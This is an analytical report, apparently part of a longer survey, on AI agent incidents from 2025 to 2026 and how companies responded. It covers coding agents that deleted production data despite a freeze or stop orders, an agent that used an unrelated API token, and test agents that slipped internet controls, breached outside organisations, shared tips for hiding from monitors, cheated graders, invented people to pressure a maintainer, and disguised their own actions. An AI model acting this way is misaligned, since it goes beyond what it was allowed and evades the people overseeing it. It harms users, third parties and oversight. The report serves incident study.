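Replit may have seen the need for separate databases before Lemkin's trial. Plushcap's summary of a Replit post that Soto linked to in May lists separate development and production databases among the security features Replit was introducing. Such summaries can get a date or tense wrong, but Lemkin also wrote in July that Replit was promising "improvements are coming soon". If the company was already planning the change, it kept selling an agent with access to live data while it built the safeguard. That could be an ordinary delay in shipping a feature. Calling it normalization of deviance would require evidence that someone at Replit had judged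 the shared database unsafe and then stopped worrying about it.

Replit kept selling the product throughout, which makes this a tolerated failure, although Replit tightened its safeguards where Microsoft had loosened Bing's. Lemkin also kept using Replit, and later gave a talk at the company about building more than ten production apps in 125 days. People had used those apps over 750,000 times (SaaStr published his account). He became more careful about what he could lose in a failure. SaaStr explains in *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* that it keeps its core content on an older, conventional website so that it would not lose that content if the AI-built homepage failed catastrophically.

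### Gemini CLI and Anuraag Gupta's files

A few days after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, another coding agent, Google's Gemini CLI, destroyed data that nobody is known to have recovered. Gemini CLI works by running commands on the user's own computer. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying it out. He is not a developer and described himself as a "curious product manager". According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder.

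WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's own analysis of what went wrong:

1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked.
2. It then moved the files, one after another, to the folder that did not exist.
3. When the destination of a move does not exist, Windows renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it.
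4. Only the last file survived.

Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo its work, so it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. The agent eventually confessed to "gross incompetence", and its account, like the earlier confession, was partly right and partly false. It correctly suggested that creating the folder had probably failed, but it also wrote that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". According to Gupta's analysis, the files had overwritten one another.

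The evidence here is better than in Lemkin's case. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's bug report, which includes what he presents as the full session record. The explanation is therefore based mainly on the commands and how Windows handles them, and only slightly on what the agent wrote afterward.

Gupta's loss was small, since the files were experiments, but it was apparently permanent. His case is arguably worse than Replit's in terms of actual, irreversible loss. It got far less attention, with one report in the AI Incident Database compared with five for Replit.

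Both agents seem to have acted on a false picture of the system they were changing. Gemini CLI treated a missing folder as if it existed. Replit's agent may have taken an empty query result as a sign that something was wrong with the database, though this relies on the agent's own account. An experienced programmer would check before doing anything destructive, for example by listing the folder's contents. Gupta identifies the lack of such a check as the central fault.

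### What autonomy contributed

An approval step could probably have stopped the Replit deletion if the software itself had blocked any command that deletes data until Lemkin confirmed it. The request would also have had to explain, in words a non-programmer understands, that the command would erase about 2,400 live records. Lemkin was away from the project and had declared a freeze, so the command would have waited and he would almost certainly have refused it. On a busy day he might have approved a vaguer request to "update the database", and many users of coding agents come to approve everything automatically.

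Lemkin had asked for an approval step. SFist reports that the agent's replies cited an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Under Feng and colleagues' levels, he had tried to be an approver, but he was only an observer because nothing enforced the instruction.

Still, permissions mattered at least as much as autonomy. If the development and production databases had been separate, the agent could have ignored the same freeze while Lemkin was away, and he would have lost only test data. A human programmer with the same access could also have run a command on live data by mistake, which is a large part of why companies separate the two databases. But a competent person seems less likely to have done so after the owner had ordered everyone to stop, and to have then declared the backups destroyed without checking.

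The Gemini case is different because approving commands one by one might not have helped. Creating a folder and moving files into it is a sensible plan, so Gupta would have had little reason to object to either command. A person who ran the same two commands in a script, without a check between them, would have lost the files in the same way. Autonomy mattered because the agent moved the files without anyone looking at the result of the first command. A glance at the desktop before the move would have shown Gupta that the folder wasn't there.

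## Agents with access to live infrastructure: Kiro, Cursor and OpenClaw

Lemkin and Gupta lost only their own data, but nine months after Lemkin's trial, a coding agent deleted the reservations of car rental companies that had never used it. In the months between, the press blamed another agent for an outage at Amazon, and a third agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop. People mostly disagree about what caused these failures. Some blame careless permissions, while others say that having wide permissions is what makes an agent autonomous.

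### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use the tool to see what they are spending. The *Financial Times* later reported that the cause was Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had introduced in July and was urging its own engineers to use. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

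According to The Decoder, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but this time it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "bypassed" the sign-off, which suggests that Kiro found a way around it. It seems more likely that the sign-off requirement never applied, because the engineer could make the change without a second person's approval.

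Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the story appeared, in which it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In a longer statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon called the cause "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

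The two accounts agree on more than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal implies. In both, an engineer's role had too much access. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not dispute the 13 hours, and in its rebuttal it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts differ more sharply on a second incident, which the *Financial Times* linked to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder also reports Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so something may have gone wrong inside the company.

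Nobody outside Amazon knows how long the deletion took or whether anyone was watching. The 13 hours are how long the recovery took, not how long anyone had to stop the agent. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step. The outage affected customers who wanted to look at their bills that day. Amazon's computing, storage and database services kept running, and the affected service came back. If Amazon is right that nobody asked about the outage, the failure was mild, though its potential reach was unusually wide.

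Afterward Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not define a peer or specify whether the rule covers access by agents. If it does, a second person would have to approve an agent's access to production. That would both tighten the agent's permissions and reduce its autonomy, so the rule doesn't show which of the two Amazon thought was at fault.

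### Cursor and the PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026, which matches the account that founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it happened like this:

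1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. To fix the mismatch, the agent set out to delete a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It needed an API token, a secret key that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
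4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out at once. The volume held the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it once it began. Crane and Railway both published the command, and the two versions match, so the evidence is better than for the Replit deletion.

The agent also wrote a confession, stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. The rule as quoted didn't strictly cover the deletion, because the agent made it through a request to Railway and not through git, a system for tracking versions of code. The guess about staging is plausible, but the confession has the same weakness as the Replit agent's, since the model wrote it afterward, in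 reply to an angry user.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway didn't warn him that the token could also delete databases, and that every Railway token in effect has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed that the token had "the maximum access possible" but said that narrower tokens existed, and conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

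The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes for scripts might not have helped Crane much. They can limit a program to one project or environment, but Crane needed a limit on which actions it could take. A token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete the live database, even if the token worked nowhere else.

The loss first affected the rental companies that used PocketOS and their customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were still paying for accounts that no longer existed.

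Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway had kept separate off-site copies for disasters, but its own software had made them look unavailable after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Crane's original post had drawn more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. It still describes three months of reservations as gone, which was fair when he wrote it but would be a poor basis for coding the incident's severity.

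Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on the Friday, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Most of the disruption therefore came from the delay in finding out that a copy existed. With quicker communication, the deletion might have disrupted the rental companies for only an afternoon.

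Railway added known safeguards to its software within days. Requests to delete a volume now take effect after 48 hours, and the user can undo them until then. The same delay protects the backups. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers create tokens. Otherwise the failure was tolerated. Tom's Hardware found no statement from the agent's makers, Cursor and Anthropic, and Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

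Crane stressed that he had been running Anthropic's flagship model, because he expected people to say he should have bought a better one. On July 30, 2026, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. If that is right, the permanent loss was greater than PocketOS's, though the case is much less well documented. Neither case shows whether newer models destroy data more or less often, since nobody has counted the runs in which they didn't.

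### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Its website advertises that it clears inboxes, sends emails and manages calendars. Fortune (2026) describes users as handing over their diaries and emails in return for saved time.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tested OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before pointing it at her real one in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep, with a comment calling it the "nuclear option".

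Yue blamed compaction, in which the software around the model condenses the older parts of a long session. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait disappeared. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had previously deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she wrote that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

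Unlike Crane, she had time to intervene. She messaged the agent at 6:00 PM to ask what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she then ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

OpenClaw did have a stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. The software apparently compared each whole message with a short list of phrases, and none of hers matched. Her messages presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation, or waited in a queue behind the deletions.

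The next version, 2026.2.24, quickly fixed that part. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), it added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and allowed trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The current OpenClaw documentation includes all three of Yue's phrases. But the stop phrase still has to be the entire message, so "stop deleting my emails" would probably not work. The change also doesn't prevent compaction from dropping an instruction.

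The harm was small and affected Yue herself. The commands in the screenshots moved messages to Gmail's trash, which keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them. Windows Central nevertheless describes a large chunk of her inbox as deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent "tried to delete" her emails, which understates what the screenshots show.

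Yue, who works on AI safety, called it a "rookie mistake" and wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had succeeded on the toy inbox for weeks. Her overconfidence is an example of the false assurance from prior success that Barkett and colleagues list.

### Did the permissions do it?

Amazon's defense of Kiro is the clearest version of the argument from permissions. Will Madden of Prisma, which makes database tools, generalizes that argument in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). He argues that catastrophic deletions "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures, because people should be able to give an agent a database and expect the database to survive. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Amazon makes Kiro and Prisma sells the kind of tool Madden wants improved.

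The argument is right that any program with the same access *could* have done the same damage in all three cases. Railway's API handled the agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script.

It is much weaker on what would have happened with an ordinary script. A script for fixing credentials in a staging environment would have stopped with an error message at the mismatch. It would not have searched unrelated files for a key and then used it to delete a disk. Nor would a script that began by only listing emails have dropped that restriction halfway through. Abdelwahab, whose employer had reason to blame the agent, similarly writes that the link between what an agent is asked to do and what it does is looser than for a person.

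Amazon's case is strongest for the Kiro outage. Engineers and ordinary deployment tools delete and rebuild environments on purpose, so a person with the same role could easily have caused it. Gizmodo responds that an agent made the error, even though a person could have. That is true, but one event can't show that the agent made the error more likely. Testing that would require comparing errors per change for agents and for engineers with similar access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts, and counts would measure only how often failures happen, not how severe they are.

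### Or is wide access what autonomy means?

The reply to Amazon is that people give agents broad permissions deliberately, because an agent can't work unattended without access.

OpenClaw's appeal is that it acts on the user's accounts, and it can't clear an inbox without permission to delete email. But the task Yue set needed only permission to read. If the software had given the agent read-only access until she approved its suggestions, losing her instruction would have done no harm. She would have had to grant wider access later, but only after seeing the list.

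PocketOS fits it badly. Crane never meant to give the agent power over his live database, and the agent didn't need that power for a task in staging. Taking the token off the disk would not have reduced the agent's useful autonomy. He had let the agent look around his files, and the token there also let it delete data. Kiro falls between the two, since an agent that fixes live systems needs some access to them but not necessarily everything its operator has.

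This suggests that permissions and autonomy explain different parts of a failure. Permissions limit the damage a run can do. Autonomy affects how likely a run is to reach that limit, because nobody is there to ask why a credential problem requires deleting a disk. On that reading, the PocketOS deletion was severe because of the token and the way the backups were stored, and it happened because nobody reviewed the command. Crane did not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. This matters because, if it did ask and he approved the request, a person had the chance to stop the deletion and missed it.

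The division isn't perfect. In Yue's case, the loss grew with every minute the agent kept running, so a lack of supervision raised severity directly. Her weeks of testing also give a rough comparison. The agent, the user and the way of working stayed the same, and the main change was the size of the inbox. The failure came when the job became long enough to trigger compaction. If her explanation is correct, the danger depended on how much the agent did between human checks, even though she never changed a setting.

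PocketOS offers a cleaner comparison and points to a third factor, whether an action can be undone. At the time, a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program with the same permission that deleted one through the API could not undo the deletion. Railway had built the API for scripts that engineers had written in advance, but an agent that improvised its commands had no way to reverse a deletion either. Crane made a broader form of this point to Leib when he said that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

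## Agents that entered other organizations' systems, 2026

Lemkin, Crane and Yue had all chosen to use the agents that failed them, but in 2026, agents run by AI laboratories also got into the computers of real organizations that had nothing to do with them. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, some with their safety filters switched off, so these incidents may not count as failures of deployed systems.

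### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and set up a shared message board on an internal server. They then searched for solutions on the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

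The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The harm was therefore mostly a loss of confidentiality, plus the cost of the cleanup. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents had also accessed four other public services.

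Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the first recorded action was on July 9, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and their access ended on July 13. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. The company connected the two events the next day and disclosed the connection on July 21.

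OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5 the company opened a security incident, and it later rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board. When it restarted the tests, the agents built a new one. OpenAI writes that the people leading the July 5 response didn't realize the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Barkett and colleagues list poor flow of safety information as one of their mechanisms, and here it seems to have mattered more than anyone's willingness to take a risk.

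Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although the parts about missed warnings reflect poorly on the company. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was narrower. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which excludes the warnings in May and June. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, says the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not set out to confirm its claims.

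### Why the agents kept going

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but it doesn't show that being stuck was their only reason for breaking into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating but believed that the grading software would also check how they got it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, which didn't help them because the software made no such check.

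Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly searched their environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and that some were rewarded after succeeding this way. A model trained like that could do the same in a later test.

The agents also wrote that the attack was off limits. One called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. These notes are better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because the agents wrote them before acting, not in response to an angry user, though the notes still may not include everything that caused the behavior.

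### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's growing list

The Australian case took much longer to surface. On June 18, during a test, an OpenAI agent reached a government statistics portal associated with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on August 11, and the case became public after another 44 days, on September 24, according to Bouke.

What the agent read is much less certain. The day after the disclosure, The Record published a story headlined *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since alleged that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He may have meant this portal. But a statistics portal may hold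 only totals, and the severity of the case depends on whether this one also held data about individual patients.

Outsiders found several of the other cases. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki to AI agents, which used its pages to share tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. When moderators started deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others to find. Anyone could edit the wiki, so this wasn't a break-in, but it left the moderators with a mess they hadn't caused. Fortune (2026) also describes close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On September 28, Hale (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI agents had scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times in three months. Scanning a site is less serious than entering it.

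By October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California's complaint, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint's figures are for incidents rather than organizations. A single incident can affect many organizations, and some incidents may have affected none outside OpenAI.

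If the complaint's figure of 27 is right, the public record included about a third of the cases OpenAI knew of. Many of the rest could be minor, or they could be the embarrassing ones. Antipov reports that, according to the state, some intrusions reached the personal data of organizations' employees, and most of these cases had never been publicized.

### Anthropic's three organizations, and other developers

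On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, the models' instructions described a simulation, but configuration errors had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models reached the organizations without breaking out of the test environment.

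Bouke gives some detail on each case:

- In April, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real system that its test target happened to coincide with, and it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package where the public could download it. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
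- An internal research model was working on a target that had expired after 24 hours. It got into an unrelated machine and ended its attack when it recognized the mistake.

The April case took more than three months to become public. In September, Anthropic added a case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its task. The command for quitting failed because of a configuration error by the people who set up the test, and the model tried seven more times to quit. It would therefore be unfair to blame the model for excessive persistence.

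Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark also reached real companies during tests, in May and July, and both cases became public in August. Gemini broke into three systems, and each time it ended the attack after working out that it had left the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that similar behavior at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. That seems right about the models' willingness to attack. But one outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Gemini, Muse Spark and Opus 4.7 hit real targets, and Bouke's audit lists a mix-up between test and real systems in all three cases. Some of the similarity across developers may therefore come from how Irregular builds its tests.

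In October, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Without evidence that the file arrived, this case is a demonstrated risk rather than a realized harm.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident at the end of July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped containment.

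In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent suspicious files to strangers, and one recipient opened a file only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

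The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI itself disclosed the incident in August and said it planned to have METR review it.

Unlike most of the other cases, this one includes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap may reflect a difference between the models, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so unsanctioned actions in one run could lead to more in later runs. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, though agents took unsanctioned actions in some correctly configured runs too.

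### Impossible tasks and open connections

Bouke's audit covers 22 incidents made public between January 2025 and September 2026. In six of them, the agent could not have completed its task within the rules. Nine reports leave this unclear, so the true share could be between 27% and 68%. A second reader, who had not seen the first reader's answers, agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. In most of the disagreements, one reader marked "unknown" where the other had reached a conclusion.

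In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an open route to the internet. The other three were two laboratory experiments that stayed inside their test environments and the deletion of a production database in July 2025, evidently Replit's. The 19 cases covered quite different situations, not just carelessness. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

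A figure close to 100% is also expected because of how such incidents come to light. An agent that tries to reach the internet and fails harms nobody outside, so its developer has little reason to publish a report. Bouke notes that the reports give no count of blocked attempts. The 19 cases therefore show that an open route helped cause the incidents, but not how often an agent with an open route misuses it.

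Thirteen of the reports state that the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Giving agents a way to hand a task to a human might prevent some of this. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that cannot be solved without cheating, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, according to Bouke. This is one of the few direct tests of a change in autonomy, because the main difference is the option to involve a human. However, it measures how often a model cheats, not how much damage the cheating does.

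### Whether these were failures of deployed systems

On a strict reading, most of these incidents weren't failures of deployed AI systems. Bouke classifies only one of the 22 as deployed misbehavior, meaning misbehavior in real use. The count is low partly because the audit requires a report from a developer, an evaluator or a public authority. That rule would exclude Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion and most failures that customers describe.

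There is a good argument for leaving the tests out. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. AISI also points out that the public can't buy these models with the filters switched off. Some officials have confused testing with release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, when the company was testing it internally.

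Mitchell's argument covers the hacking tests but not every case. Bouke traces the German wiki edits to training, and Fortune describes messages on text-sharing sites in which agents coordinated to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access to it. Such use is much closer to deployment than a hacking exercise is.

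These incidents are best counted separately. They are evidence of what capable agents do to outsiders when filters are off and nobody is monitoring them, and several caused harm. But adding them to a series that starts with Bing Chat would produce a jump in 2026 largely because the series had begun to include laboratory tests. The disclosures also came close together. The audit's events cluster between April and July and its disclosures between July and September, and at least one disclosed event dates from October 2025. Developers may have gone back through their records after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which case some of the apparent surge reflects more searching for incidents.

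### What the laboratories stopped, and what has resumed

AI laboratories reacted more strongly to failures in 2026 than Microsoft, which had kept Bing Chat running, or Replit, which had kept selling its agent. Their reaction is the main evidence against the idea that companies tolerate every failure. OpenAI locked away the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, and experts put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to a source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned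 About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

The first round of pauses was short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI cited Astra's hacking abilities, as well as the incident, as a reason for slowing down.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment again and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had described a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was among them and the allegation is accurate, the company broke the new rule about a month after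 announcing it, though a single breach doesn't amount to normalization of deviance.

The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after the escape. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished product costs a company more than delaying a training run.

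OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. In November, Antipov reported uncertainty about the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a possible delay. OpenAI had not linked that model to the incidents. Work on a successor suggests that development continued in some form, but it doesn't show when the September pause ended. OpenAI has also agreed to let researchers from Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations examine its internal systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

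Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a halt to outside hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day, so the pause didn't stop its releases for long. AISI halted the related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It has promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, but its report gives no date for resuming.

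Before these responses, the same organizations had let warnings pass. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This differs a little from the *Challenger* pattern, in which the standard itself slipped, because AISI kept the same standard while the models became more capable. Its earlier tests had been uneventful and gave it no reason to look again.

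### The official inquiries

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company. The US Federal Trade Commission has confirmed a wider investigation that also covers Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair competition, creating a public nuisance and, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations.

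California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it can prove. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be up to $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. A court could count many more violations. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could have more effect than a fine of that size because it would make some of the safeguards OpenAI now sets for itself legally binding.

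## The incidents compared: consequences, reversibility and response

The table compares eleven incidents in the order they happened. "Operator" here means the company or body responsible for the system or, in the PocketOS case, the hosting company that carried out the deletion.

| Case | Autonomy at the moment of failure | Realized harm | Harm avoided by luck or backup | Reach | Reversible? | Time in which a person could have stopped it | What the operator did next |
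|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, Feb 2023 | Low: one reply per message | Distress to some testers | None known | Users | Yes | Any turn | Capped chats, then loosened the cap |
| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer III, Feb 2024 | Low | A death; the chatbot's part is an allegation | None | User and family | No | Months | Kept the app running, settled the suit |
| Meta's Big sis Billie, Mar 2025 | Low | A death on a trip the chatbot had proposed | None | User and family | No | Hours; the family tried | Tightened rules on children, kept adult romance |
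| Replit, Jul 2025 | High: nothing enforced the freeze | A day without data | Permanent loss of about 2,400 records | User and his company | Yes | Unknown; he was away | Separated test and live data |
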